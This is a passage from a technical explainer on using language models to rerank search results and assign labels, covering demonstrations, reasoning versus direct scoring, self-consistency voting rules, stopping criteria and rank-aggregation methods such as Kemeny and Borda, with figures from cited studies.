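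Drozdov, Zhuang and colleagues (2023), in *PaRaDe*, tested demonstrations with a different pointwise score, the probability of the query given the passage. Each demonstration paired a passage with a query it answers. The table gives NDCG@10 averaged over their nine datasets, with demonstrations they chose for their difficulty.

| Model | No demonstrations | One | Four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flan-T5-XL | 60.2 | 62.6 | 63.1 |
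| Flan-T5-XXL | 63.6 | 65.5 | 65.5 |
| PaLM 2-S | 61.4 | 63.8 | 65.7 |

The choice of demonstration mattered a great deal. Drozdov and colleagues tried 100 random demonstrations, one at a time, with Flan-T5-XXL. Compared with using no demonstration, all 100 improved the result on 25.9% of queries and worsened it on 11.1%. On most of the remaining queries, the result depended on which demonstration they used. Adding more random demonstrations hardly raised the median.

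Choosing demonstrations with similar queries works well for many classification tasks but did little here. Similarity was significantly correlated with better ranking only 5% of the time, about what chance would produce at the usual significance threshold. One likely reason is that every demonstration was a correct match, so there was no label to copy. In classification, a similar example's label may well be right for the new text.

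Drozdov and colleagues count a demonstration as difficult if the model assigns a low probability to its query given its passage. The most difficult of the 100 demonstrations scored 64.1, compared with an average of 62.8. Some query-passage pairs are improbable because they are mislabelled, so the researchers removed those by hand when selecting from the full training data.

These models date from 2022 and 2023, and stronger ones may gain less. Listwise prompts leave less room for demonstrations because each demonstration is a whole list with its correct order. With 20 passages per window, one demonstration roughly doubles the length of the prompt.

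### Reasoning about one passage at a time

*Rank1* (2025) introduced a pointwise reranker that reasons before it answers "true" or "false". On several datasets in BRIGHT, a benchmark where matching a question to the right passage takes some reasoning, it scored nearly twice as high as other rerankers. But those rerankers were trained differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

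*Don't "Overthink" Passage Reranking* (Jedidi, Chuang and colleagues, 2025) compares rerankers trained with and without chains of thought. Jedidi and colleagues used the Rank1 training data, about 386,000 examples built from MS MARCO, a collection of web searches and passages. Each example has a query, a passage, a chain of thought by DeepSeek-R1, and a label. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on these examples, then fine-tuned the same base models on the same examples with the chains removed. Their 7B reasoning reranker scored 27.8 on BRIGHT, close to the original Rank1's 27.5.

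They also tested the reasoning rerankers with reasoning switched off, by filling in the reasoning with a single sentence, "Okay, I think I have finished thinking", so that the model only had to give the label. The table shows average NDCG@10 over five MS MARCO test sets and the twelve BRIGHT datasets.

| Model size | MS MARCO, plain | MS MARCO, reasoning | MS MARCO, reasoning off | BRIGHT, plain | BRIGHT, reasoning | BRIGHT, reasoning off |
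| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5B | 61.3 | 55.9 | 56.7 | 19.0 | 15.6 | 11.6 |
| 3B | 61.5 | 57.8 | 58.3 | 24.6 | 23.6 | 23.4 |
| 7B | 62.4 | 57.4 | 58.8 | 31.0 | 27.8 | 30.8 |

The plain reranker scored higher than the reasoning reranker at every size on both benchmarks, though not on every individual BRIGHT dataset. On competition mathematics, the reasoning reranker scored higher at all three sizes, but no score there was above 6.

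The BRIGHT figures look worse compared with the rerankers' initial ranking, which already scored 27.0. The 7B reasoning model improved on it by less than a point, and both smaller sizes made it worse, with or without reasoning. The first stage had an advantage because it searched with queries expanded with GPT-4's reasoning, which the rerankers didn't see.

At 7B, switching the reasoning off closed nearly all of the gap on BRIGHT but only 1.4 of the 5 points on MS MARCO, so writing out the reasoning can't explain the whole gap there. A model trained on reasoning chains may have had less training in scoring passages directly.

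Jedidi and colleagues mainly blame the extreme scores that reasoning produces, as in the safety tests described earlier. One of their examples pairs the query "how to help a jammed finger" with a passage that compares jammed and broken fingers and mentions in passing that a splint can treat both. The model's reasoning included the phrase "somewhat relevant" to describe the passage but ended in "true", for a score of 0.999. The plain reranker gave it 0.374. A passage full of treatment advice should rank above this one, but it can hardly score higher than 0.999.

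Self-consistency makes the scores less extreme. Jedidi and colleagues sampled eight chains of thought per passage and averaged the scores instead of counting votes. This raised the 7B reasoning model's score from 57.4 to 59.2 on MS MARCO and from 27.8 to 30.7 on BRIGHT, still below the plain reranker's 62.4 and 31.0. Ranking 100 passages this way takes 800 chains of thought. On BRIGHT, turning the reasoning off did just as well with a small fraction of the compute.

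In *Beyond Polarization*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison to models of up to 32B parameters. Across seven Qwen models and three test sets, the plain reranker beat the reasoning reranker trained on DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought in 20 of 21 cases. It also won on all three test sets with Llama 3.1 8B. To improve the reasoning rerankers, they then used reinforcement learning that rewarded correct labels. This brought classification accuracy up to that of the plain rerankers in eight of nine cases, but the reasoning rerankers still ranked worse in all nine.

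In one experiment, Qwen3 8B was trained to give a label, then its reasoning, then the same label again. Ranking by the probability of the first label scored 72.7 on the 2019 MS MARCO test, while ranking by the second scored 68.2. The model and the output were the same in both cases, so the loss must come from reading the score after the reasoning.

Chen, Liu and colleagues also tested prompts without any fine-tuning, which is closer to what most people do. Direct answers gave better rankings than asking for a reason first in 14 of 18 cases, with three losses and a tie. These counts leave out the smallest model, which couldn't follow the direct prompt. Many of the differences on MS MARCO were under a point. On BRIGHT, asking for a reason first lowered the scores of five of the six models by 1.9 to 5.2 points and raised Qwen2.5 7B's score by 4.2.

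### Reasoning about a whole list

The evidence in favour of reasoning comes from listwise rerankers. Liu, Ma and colleagues built ReasonRank by training Qwen2.5 models on about 13,000 lists that cover questions from expert forums, coding, mathematics and web search. DeepSeek-R1 picked out the relevant passages for most of these, and in a separate step it ranked each list with written reasoning. The researchers discarded lists where the ranking disagreed too much with the relevance labels. They fine-tuned on the rest and then applied reinforcement learning with the reward

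$$R = \text{NDCG@10} + 0.2 \times \text{Recall@10} + 0.1 \times \text{RBO}$$

Recall@10 is the share of relevant passages that reach the top ten of the window, and RBO (rank-biased overlap) measures similarity to DeepSeek-R1's ranking. Recall matters because only the top ten passages move on to the next position of the sliding window. If a window has two relevant passages, placing them 1st and 11th gives an NDCG@10 of 0.61, and placing them 9th and 10th gives only 0.36, even though only the second order keeps both passages for the next window.

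On BRIGHT, ReasonRank scored 35.7 at 7B and 38.0 at 32B, against 32.6 for the best earlier reranker in the comparison and 30.6 for the starting order. A 7B version trained in the same two stages, but to give its ranking directly, scored 33.6. Reasoning therefore added about 2 points, and the model would have beaten every earlier reranker without it. Training a reasoning version on only the web searches lowered the score more, by 5.7 points, but that version also had less than a quarter of the data.

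Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *REARANK*, used reinforcement learning alone, with just 179 labelled queries. They drew 50 random sets of 20 passages for each query, which gave about 12,000 training lists after filtering. The reward was mostly the share of the possible improvement that the model achieved:

$$r = \frac{\text{NDCG}_{\text{new}} - \text{NDCG}_{\text{start}}}{\text{NDCG}_{\text{best}} - \text{NDCG}_{\text{start}}}$$

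The table compares REARANK with two general models that had no training for this task. BEIR is a mixed collection of ordinary search tasks.

| Model | Reasoning | MS MARCO | BEIR | BRIGHT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 7B | not requested | 65.5 | 50.1 | 15.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | requested in the prompt | 65.9 | 51.4 | 15.4 |
| REARANK 7B | off | 68.2 | 52.9 | 16.4 |
| REARANK 7B | on | 72.0 | 54.6 | 17.7 |
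| Qwen3 32B | off | 70.9 | 54.3 | 17.8 |
| Qwen3 32B | on | 71.6 | 54.1 | 18.2 |

REARANK ranks clearly better when it reasons. This is weaker evidence for reasoning than ReasonRank's result, because REARANK was never trained to rank without reasoning, and a version trained to do so might have ranked as well without it. Reasoning made little difference for the two general models.

Lu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reasoning in Document Ranking*, reached the opposite conclusion about lists. They trained Qwen3 4B and 8B on the ReasonRank data, with and without reasoning, and the models without reasoning scored 0.4 to 1.7 points higher on BRIGHT. The reasoning models scored higher only on a sample of the training lists, so they may have fitted the training data more closely without learning to rank new lists better.

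### What could reconcile the results

The format probably explains most of the disagreement. With no extra training, Qwen3 32B lost 5.2 points on BRIGHT from reasoning when it judged passages one at a time (pointwise), but gained 0.4 when it ordered lists (listwise). Lu and colleagues found a similar contrast between their trained models, which lost 9.0 and 6.1 points with pointwise reasoning and under 2 with listwise reasoning. A listwise model writes its order directly, so it doesn't need finely graded probabilities after the reasoning. It can also use the reasoning to compare passages, which a pointwise model can't do.

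The benefit of reasoning also depends on training. In ReasonRank, reasoning added only 0.2 points after fine-tuning but 2.1 after reinforcement learning, which rewards good rankings rather than imitation of another model's reasoning. REARANK also used such rewards, while Jedidi and colleagues did not.

That does not explain the result from Lu and colleagues, who used both the ReasonRank data and reinforcement learning. Their base models and first stage were different, and chance may also play a part. When Chen, Liu and colleagues trained the same plain pointwise reranker three times, its BRIGHT scores had a standard deviation of 0.7. If listwise training varies as much, gaps of one or two points between single runs are weak evidence in either direction. The effect of reasoning on listwise ranking seems small and may depend on the model.

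Whether reasoning helps depends less on the type of query than one might expect. ReasonRank's 7B model beat RankZephyr, an older listwise reranker without reasoning, by 13 points on the hard questions in BRIGHT and by only 0.2 on BEIR. The two models had very different training data, however, so reasoning may not explain the larger gain on BRIGHT. In REARANK, reasoning added more points on ordinary web searches than on BRIGHT, and it lowered the scores of Jedidi and colleagues' pointwise rerankers on both. *Re3Rank* (2026) suggests that reasoning helps most when the relevant evidence is spread over several passages. This would also favour listwise rerankers, because a pointwise model sees only one passage at a time.

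### Reasoning once per query

A listwise reranker with a sliding window reasons about the same query nine times. *QReason* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared ReasonRank's chains of thought for the same query across different windows and found an average similarity above 90%. The measure compares overall meaning, so any two discussions of one query would probably score fairly high. Still, part of each chain does concern only the query, such as what the person wants and what a useful passage would contain.

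QReason generates reasoning only once per query. A 7B model writes a short description of what to look for, the software appends it to the query, and a second model ranks every window without further reasoning. To train the 7B model, the researchers first had DeepSeek-R1 write such reasoning while it could see the relevant passages. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the 7B model for reasoning that led to better rankings, without showing it those passages.

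| Reranker | BRIGHT, original query | BRIGHT, with QReason | Average time per dataset with QReason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 32.8 | 35.2 | 577 seconds |
| Qwen3 30B | 34.5 | 35.5 | not reported |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 35.5 | 36.9 | 190 seconds |
| ReasonRank 32B | 36.5 | not tested | 1,491 seconds |

With Qwen3.5, QReason slightly outscored ReasonRank and was 7.9 times as fast. Part of the speedup comes from the newer reranker, which runs only a fraction of its network for each token. The Qwen2.5 row is a fairer comparison because ReasonRank 32B started from the same model. In that row, QReason was 2.6 times as fast and scored 1.3 points lower, using a reranker with no training in ranking.

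Reasoning about the query doesn't always help. When Zhang, Liu and colleagues used GPT-4's reasoning about the queries instead, the scores of the three general rerankers changed by +0.2, −2.6 and +0.3 points. Those rewrites were meant for first-stage retrieval, where extra terms can bring in more relevant passages. A reranker may treat the same terms as requirements and rank the wrong passages higher.

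Qwen3.5 scored 35.5 using the original query, without ranking training, demonstrations or reasoning. This was about the same as the 35.4 that ReasonRank 7B scored in the same tests, and it may be the most useful result for someone who only wants to write a prompt.

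## Voting over sampled labels

Self-consistency runs one chain-of-thought prompt several times on the same text and keeps the most common label. In the five runs on the blender message, "mixed" won three votes to two. Whether the vote beats a single run depends on how often the model labels that text correctly and how its wrong answers are spread over the other labels.

### What the vote estimates

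The share of runs that give an answer $a$ estimates $P(a \mid x)$, the probability of that answer summed over all the reasoning the model might write. Wang and colleagues call this marginalising out the reasoning.

Suppose a model writes one chain of thought 30% of the time, and that chain ends in "negative". It writes each of seven other chains 10% of the time, and they all end in "mixed". Greedy decoding would probably produce the most likely chain and answer "negative". A vote over many samples combines the seven other chains, so "mixed" wins with about 70% of the votes.

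A few runs give only a rough estimate of how often the model gives each label. In the earlier invented example, the model answers "mixed" in 59% of runs on the blender message. A vote over five runs would then return "mixed" about 67% of the time and "negative" about 33%, so two people running the vote could easily get different labels.

### The arithmetic of a vote

With two labels and an odd number $m$ of independent runs, each correct with probability $p$, the vote is correct with probability

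$$\sum_{k > m/2} \binom{m}{k} p^k (1-p)^{m-k}$$

For $p = 0.6$ and five runs, this is 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 68.3%. For $p = 0.4$, it is 31.7%. Voting makes the more probable answer win more often, whether or not it is correct. It needs many runs when the two labels are close in probability. Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, calculate that a model with a 60% chance of being right needs 40 votes to raise that chance to 90%.

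The formula assumes that the runs are independent, which is reasonable for a single text because each run is a fresh draw from the same model and prompt. But some texts are harder than others, so the formula doesn't apply to a model's average accuracy over a dataset. For example, a model with 60% accuracy might get six texts in ten right every time and the other four wrong every time, in which case voting would change nothing.

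Suppose a model assigns one of two labels to each of 100 messages. In each run, it has a 90% chance of labeling each of the 70 easy messages correctly and a 40% chance for each of the 30 hard ones.

| Runs per message | Expected accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 75.0% |
| 5 | 78.9% |
| 25 | 74.6% |
| No limit | 70.0% |

Five votes correct most of the occasional mistakes on easy messages and still get some hard messages right by chance. With more votes, these chance successes become rarer, and accuracy approaches the share of messages whose most probable label is correct. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) cites experiments in which accuracy rose and then fell as the number of calls grew, and *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports the same kind of harm on hard science questions.

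With more than two labels, the correct one can win with less than half the votes. With enough samples, a correct label with a probability of 40% wins against three wrong labels with 20% each, but loses if one wrong label has 45%.

Gui, Chen and Shen (2026), in *Which Answers Agree?*, consider a pool of 20 answers, eight of them correct. They draw nine at random and take a vote, breaking ties at random. The vote is right 97.8% of the time if the 12 wrong answers are all different, but only 20.5% of the time if they are all the same.

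Classification is closer to the second case. With three labels, the 12 wrong answers can at best split six and six, and the same calculation then gives 53.7%.

### Why direct answers gain little

If a model answers directly with a one-token label, sampling at temperature 1 draws "mixed", "negative" and "positive" with the probabilities the model computes for them. A vote over many samples therefore finds the most probable label, which a single call can already find by greedy decoding or by comparing the label probabilities.

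A small vote does worse than that. With the earlier probabilities of 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10, a vote over five sampled direct answers would return "mixed" only about 66% of the time, with ties broken at random. Sampling direct answers is useful mainly for estimating the probabilities when the provider hides them.

Voting can produce a better label than this only if something before the label varies, such as the reasoning or the prompt.

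Ghosh and Jiang (2025) tested both kinds of vote in *ConMeC*. The task was to spot metonymy, where a word stands for something related to it, as when "stadium" means the crowd in "the stadium erupted". People labelled 6,000 sentences, 28% of them as metonymic. One prompt asked only for the label. The other had the model put the target word in a category, such as container or location, and then reason through instructions written for that category. The table gives F1 for the metonymic sentences.

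| Votes | Llama 3.1 70B, simple prompt | Llama 3.1 70B, reasoning | Llama 3.1 8B, reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 54.2 | 63.3 | 47.3 |
| 3 | 54.3 | 64.4 | 48.3 |
| 5 | 54.4 | 65.1 | 47.9 |
| 7 | 54.5 | 67.4 | 48.0 |
| 9 | 54.4 | 68.3 | 48.1 |

Voting barely improved results with the simple prompt, as the argument above predicts. With reasoning, it raised the large model's score by five points. Precision and recall both rose by more than four points, so the gain did not come only from applying the label more often.

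The small model gained less than a point, which Ghosh and Jiang attribute to its size. The vote arithmetic suggests a possible reason, since a weaker model's most probable answer is wrong on more sentences, and voting lowers accuracy on those sentences.

### The first results on labelling

Wang and colleagues are best known for their arithmetic results, but they also tested tasks where chain of thought could lower accuracy. In the first three rows of the table, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions. All figures are accuracies for PaLM 540B.

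| Dataset | Direct answer | One chain of thought | Vote over sampled chains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| e-SNLI | 85.8 | 81.0 | 88.4 |
| RTE | 84.8 | 79.1 | 86.3 |
| ANLI, first round | 69.1 | 68.8 | 78.5 |
| BoolQ | 71.3 | 74.2 | 78.4 |

On e-SNLI and RTE, a single chain of thought lowered accuracy by five or six points compared with answering directly. Voting over several sampled chains recovered the loss and ended slightly ahead of the direct answer. The direct prompt ran only once, but repeating it would have added little, so the comparison is fairer than it looks.

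They also found that voting works better when the chains of reasoning vary more. Beam search, which keeps several of the most probable continuations, produces similar chains. On a set of algebra questions, a small model scored 21.2% with a vote over ten beam-search chains and 25.3% with a vote over ten sampled chains.

PaLM dates from 2022, so these gains are a poor guide to how much voting helps current models. In *TextReasoningBench*, described earlier, large models scored only about one point higher on average with voting than when answering directly.

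### Voting across prompts

A different way to get variety is to reword the prompt. Liu (2026), in *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, wrote 20 prompts that asked for the same thing, half formal and half conversational. Two models used each prompt at temperature 0 to sort 500 questions into six categories by the type of answer they call for.

Accuracy varied widely with the wording of the prompt, from 54.6% to 80.8% for GPT-4o mini and from 39.2% to 75.6% for Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4o mini's best prompt told it to examine the meaning of the question and identify the type of answer. Its worst prompt asked what kind of answer somebody would expect if they asked the question.

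Liu then took votes across prompts and measured how often two such votes gave a question the same label. For GPT-4o mini, agreement rose from 71% between single prompts to nearly 90% with five prompts per vote and about 95% with ten. Some of this rise may come from overlap between the groups of prompts. Two random groups of ten drawn from the same 20 prompts have five in common on average, which makes their votes more likely to agree.

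Voting over ten prompts also raised accuracy by about 9%. For GPT-4o mini, which averaged 71.8%, that would mean about 78% if the increase is relative, or 81% if it is in percentage points. The best single prompt did about as well with a tenth of the computation, but finding it requires labelled examples, which voting doesn't need.

In a second task, the models rated political statements on a six-step scale of truthfulness. Liu concludes that wording matters less when a task depends on factual knowledge, but the evidence for this is weak. The average rating was about equally close to the truth with every prompt, but pairs of prompts gave identical ratings to only 46% to 71% of the statements. Agreement varied little from pair to pair but was not high. Liu also warns that votes can agree on a wrong label.

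Changing the demonstrations is another option. *PromptGuard at BLP-2025 Task 1* (2025) describes a Bengali hate speech classifier that runs the prompt three times at temperature 0, with different examples each time. If no label gets more than half the votes, it runs the prompt up to ten more times with new examples.

Shuffling the demonstrations seems to help less than sampling multiple chains of thought. When Wang and colleagues gave LaMDA 137B the same school mathematics examples in 40 different orders and decoded greedily, voting raised accuracy from 17.1% to 19.2%. Voting over 40 chains sampled with one prompt reached 27.7%. These were arithmetic problems, so the gap may be different for labels.

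The votes can also come from different models, which may make different mistakes. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) reports that votes of three models on harmful election posts generally agreed better with human labels than single models did, particularly when the models came from different families, though satire remained difficult. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), a vote across models raised agreement with human coders by 0.07 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The paper also notes that a vote may override a well-founded minority reading.

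### Ranked votes

A plurality vote uses only the first choice of each run. In *Ranked Voting based Self-Consistency of Large Language Models*, Wang, Wang and Huang (2025) had the model end its reasoning by ranking the possible answers, then applied three rules from elections and search to combine the rankings.

Suppose nine runs rank the labels for a message like this (invented numbers):

| Runs | First | Second | Third |
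| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | negative | mixed | positive |
| 3 | positive | mixed | negative |
| 2 | mixed | positive | negative |

A plurality vote picks "negative", with four first places.

**Instant-runoff voting** repeatedly removes the label with the fewest first-place votes and transfers those votes to the next choice, until one label has more than half. Here it removes "mixed" and transfers its two votes to "positive", which wins five to four.

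**The Borda count** gives a label three points for first place, two for second and one for third. "Mixed" wins with 20 points, against 17 for each of the others.

**Reciprocal rank** gives a label 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second and 1/3 for third. "Negative" wins with a total of 5.67, ahead of "mixed" with 5.50 and "positive" with 5.33.

So the same nine runs can yield any of the three labels. The Borda count favours a compromise label that few runs rank last. That may suit "mixed", which lies between the other two, but it makes less sense for labels such as "refund" and "repair". With only two labels, the first choice determines the whole ranking, so all the rules agree.

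Wang, Wang and Huang tested these rules with eight runs on six question-answering datasets. The best rule beat a plurality vote by an average of 5.3 points with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0.5 with GPT-4 Turbo, and the gains for the eight small open models were in between. Much of GPT-3.5's gain came from date questions and word unscrambling, which have no fixed list of answers. On the three multiple-choice datasets, which are closer to labelling, reciprocal rank gained about 1.6 points.

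Asking for a ranking also changes the reasoning, because the model has to consider every option. To test the effect of this change, Wang, Wang and Huang took the top answer from a single ranked response by Llama 3 8B. It was not consistently better than the answer from an ordinary response, so most of the gain for that model probably came from the voting.

### Weighted votes

Another refinement is to give some runs more weight. In the rule of Taubenfeld and colleagues, the model rates its confidence $c_i$ in each of its $m$ answers $a_i$, and the label with the largest total weight wins:

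$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a)\, \frac{e^{c_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{c_j/T}}$$

Here $T$ sets how much the confidence counts. Suppose three runs return "mixed" with a confidence of 0.6 and two return "negative" with 0.9. At $T = 1$, "mixed" wins with 53% of the weight. At $T = 0.5$, "negative" wins with 55%. A very high $T$ gives the same result as a plain vote, and a very low one picks the label from the most confident run.

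The best measure of confidence was the probability the model gave to "yes" when asked whether its answer was correct. Asking this added only about 20 prompt tokens to each run. Across nine models and four datasets of mathematics, exam and reasoning questions, a vote over ten runs weighted by confidence was as accurate, on average, as an unweighted vote over 18.6 runs.

That saving sounds larger than the accuracy gain, which was only 1.1% in relative terms with ten runs each, because a small improvement takes many extra votes once accuracy has nearly levelled off.

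Confidence helps a vote only if it differs between right and wrong answers to the same text. A model that gave 0.95 to every answer on easy texts and 0.05 to every answer on hard ones could be well calibrated, but its confidence would be useless for voting. The best-calibrated measure that Taubenfeld and colleagues tested saved the fewest runs. Even their best measure gave the right answer higher confidence in only 62.3% of pairs of right and wrong answers, compared with 50% by chance.

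Wang and colleagues found no gain from weighting each output by its length-adjusted probability. PaLM scored 74.1% on school mathematics with this weighting and 74.4% with a plain vote, because the model assigned all its outputs similar probabilities. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) found no significant gain over plain voting in any of 280 combinations of method, dataset and model.

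### Stopping when the votes agree

If the first four runs all say "negative", a fifth is unlikely to matter. A widely used stopping rule, Adaptive-Consistency, looks at the vote counts $v_1$ and $v_2$ of the two leading labels. As *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) describes it, the rule treats the leader's true share $\theta$ as unknown, with every value equally likely at the start, and stops when

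$$P(\theta > 0.5 \mid v_1, v_2) \geq \text{threshold}, \qquad \theta \sim \text{Beta}(v_1 + 1,\, v_2 + 1)$$

With a threshold of 95%, sampling continues at three votes to none (93.8%) and stops at four to none (96.9%). The leader needs six votes if there is one dissenting vote, and eight if there are two. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) describes a simpler rule, which stops sampling when all the answers in a recent window agree.

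Stopping early seems to reduce accuracy only slightly. Adaptive-Consistency was within a point of the ordinary vote on average for every model in Wang, Wang and Huang's experiments. The number of runs it saves depends on how often the runs agree. In *Stable LLM Ensemble* (2025), which sampled at a high temperature of 1.5, five runs agreed completely on only 225 of 1,000 texts. Stopping early also adds delay because the runs can no longer all go in parallel, as noted in *Confidence-Weighted Token Set Cover for Early Hypothesis Pruning in Self-Consistency* (2025).

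Close votes are expensive to settle. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Self-Consistency*, give the number of runs that the best possible stopping rule needs to identify the model's most probable answer with an error rate of $\delta$. For small $\delta$ and a narrow gap, it is roughly

$$\frac{2(p_1 + p_2)}{(p_1 - p_2)^2} \ln \frac{1}{\delta}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities of the two leading answers. If these are 40% and 30%, an error rate of 5% takes about 420 runs. And all those runs only establish what the model tends to answer, which may be wrong.

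Reading the label probabilities at the end of each chain can reduce the number of runs needed, because a run that ends with 0.55 for "mixed" and 0.45 for "negative" contains more information than the one label drawn from it. The 420 runs would shrink to about 30 if every chain ended with the same probabilities, but all 420 would still be needed if every chain ended with a probability of 1 for some label.

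Huang and colleagues turned this into a stopping rule. On exam questions, with models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, it used 46% to 96% fewer runs than rules that count only the answers. The reduction was largest where the leading answers were closest. The rule would reduce runs much less for a model whose scores after reasoning are nearly all 0 or 1, like the guard that Na tested.

### Ties, failed runs and the number of votes

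An odd number of runs rules out ties when there are two possible labels, but not when there are three. If the three labels have probabilities of 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10, five runs end in a tie about 16% of the time. Software that returns whichever tied label comes first in its list will favour that label throughout the dataset. Breaking ties at random or with another run avoids this.

Wang, Wang and Huang broke ties using the probabilities of the answers' tokens, when these were available. Ranked voting also produced fewer ties. On a set of commonsense questions, the tie rate was 5.1% for plurality voting and 2.3% for reciprocal-rank voting.

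Runs that end without a readable label should not count as votes. Gui and colleagues compared excluding these runs with counting them all as votes for the same wrong answer. Where few outputs were invalid, the choice changed accuracy by at most 0.3 points. In an older collection where 23% were invalid, it changed accuracy by up to 49 points, because the invalid runs, counted together, won the vote.

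Some users may want to accept a label only if it has more than half the votes. Gui and colleagues found that, with nine votes, the correct answer won a plurality more often than a majority, by a median of 5.8 points. Users who require a majority could pass the texts without one to a person.

Five to ten runs are usually enough. Wang and colleagues got most of their gains within that range. However, the large Llama model's metonymy scores were still rising at nine runs. Gui and colleagues found that going from 9 to 17 votes added only 0.2 to 0.6 points on a large set of graduate-level questions. On smaller datasets, the change ranged from a loss of 0.2 points to a gain of 3.3.

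Voting over nine runs costs about nine times as much as a single run, and the money may be better spent on a stronger model or on fine-tuning. In the metonymy study, a single run of GPT-4o had a macro-F1 of 77.9, while the large Llama model reached 76.5 with voting. BERT, a much smaller and older model that Ghosh and Jiang fine-tuned on labelled sentences, scored 82.9.

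## Combining sampled rankings and free-text answers

Plurality voting counts identical answers, but two sampled rankings or essays are rarely identical. Twenty passages have about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ possible orders, so 50 runs could give 50 different rankings that agree about almost every pair of passages. The general remedy is to choose the output $y$ that is closest on average to the $m$ sampled outputs:

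$$\hat{y} = \arg\min_y \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} d(y, y_i)$$

Here $d$ is a distance between two outputs. If $d$ is 0 for identical labels and 1 for different ones, this is a plurality vote. Rankings and texts need a distance that can also take values in between, and the choice of distance determines how much two outputs agree.

### The Kemeny consensus

The Kendall tau distance between two rankings is the number of pairs that they put in opposite orders. ABC and ACB disagree only about B and C, so their distance is 1. ABC and CBA disagree about all three pairs, so theirs is 3. Many papers report the Kendall tau correlation instead, which rescales the distance for $n$ items so that identical rankings score 1 and reversed ones score −1:

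$$\tau = 1 - \frac{2d}{n(n-1)/2}$$

The Kemeny consensus is the ranking with the smallest total Kendall tau distance to the samples. It doesn't have to be one of them. Suppose three runs rank three help pages ABC, ACB and BAC. Each ranking has one vote, so a plurality vote can't choose between them, but the distances can:

| Possible consensus | Distance to ABC | Distance to ACB | Distance to BAC | Total |
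| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ABC | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| ACB | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| BAC | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| BCA | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| CAB | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| CBA | 3 | 2 | 2 | 7 |

ABC has the lowest total, 2. Comparing the items in pairs gives the same ranking, since two of the three runs put A above B, all three put A above C, and two put B above C. According to *Beyond Kemeny Medians* (2026), when the majority preferences form no cycle and no pair is tied, the consensus is unique and ranks the items by how many others they beat.

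Majority preferences can form a cycle. If the three runs give ABC, BCA and CAB, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two to one. Any order has to overrule at least one of these majorities. ABC, BCA and CAB tie with a total distance of 4, and the other three orders have 5. Software has to break the tie, and an alphabetical rule would favour page A every time.

There is also a statistical argument for the Kemeny consensus. Suppose each run is an independent, noisy copy of some central ranking $\sigma_0$, and rankings become less likely the further they are from it:

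$$P(\sigma) \propto e^{-\theta\, d(\sigma, \sigma_0)}$$

In the Mallows model, a larger $\theta$ means less noise. *Decentralized Ranking Aggregation via Gossip* (2026) notes that under this model the Kemeny consensus is the maximum-likelihood estimate of the central ranking. But the central ranking is only the one that the runs scatter around, so if all the runs share a bias, the central ranking has it too.

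Finding the consensus is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast for every long list. Approximating it is easy, though. Bito, Ren and He (2026), in *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, sort the items by their average share of pairwise wins, then repeatedly make the swap that most reduces the total distance, until no swap helps.

### Borda counting and other rules

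The Borda count, which the previous section applied to labels, sorts items by their average rank. Sorting by average share of pairwise wins gives the same order, so Bito and colleagues' procedure amounts to a Borda count followed by corrections.

The two rules can give different results. Suppose three runs return ABC and two return BCA. Page A has an average rank of 1.8 and page B has 1.6, so Borda puts B first. Kemeny puts A first, because ABC has a total distance of 4 and BAC has 5. The results differ because the two runs that prefer B also put A below C, which worsens A's average rank. Without C, A would beat B by three to two under both rules. This is a minor problem for a search engine, since a page that no run ranks first can affect which of two good pages appears at the top.

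The choice of rule seems to make little difference in practice. *Found in the Middle* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared Kemeny with reciprocal rank fusion, which adds $1/(60 + \text{rank})$ to an item's score for each run. Kemeny did better in eight of ten comparisons, but by only 0.23 points on average. Reciprocal rank fusion achieved 93.5% of Kemeny's improvement and is simple enough to compute in a spreadsheet.

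Some rules deal with cycles directly. *LA-MARRVEL* (2025) uses ranked pairs to merge several sampled rankings of the genes that might explain a patient's rare disease. This rule accepts pairwise majorities from the largest margin to the smallest and skips any that would complete a cycle. If A beats B by seven votes, B beats C by five and C beats A by one, the rule accepts the first two and skips the third, which gives the ranking ABC. When all the margins are equal, ranked pairs needs a tie-breaker, like any other rule.

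Models also leave items out of their rankings. *LLMs Judge Themselves* (2025) gives an example where discarding one incomplete ranking produces the order 3, 2, 1, 4, 5, 6, while using the pairs of items it does rank produces 2, 3, 1, 4, 5, 6. *LA-MARRVEL* instead adds the missing genes at the end, in the order of the initial list. Adding missing items this way is also common in search, but Qiao, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias* that it can carry the initial order over into the output.

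### The order of the input list

The initial order matters because language models rank the same items differently when the prompt lists them differently. Qiao and colleagues put the relevant passage at each of 20 positions, and three existing rerankers did worse when it came late in the list. Qiao and colleagues also trained a 7B reranker without shuffling. Its average NDCG@10 over ten datasets was 50.2 with the passages in their first-stage order and 40.3 with the same passages shuffled. *ResRank* (2026) reports a loss of over 6 points from reversing the list and a smaller loss from random order.

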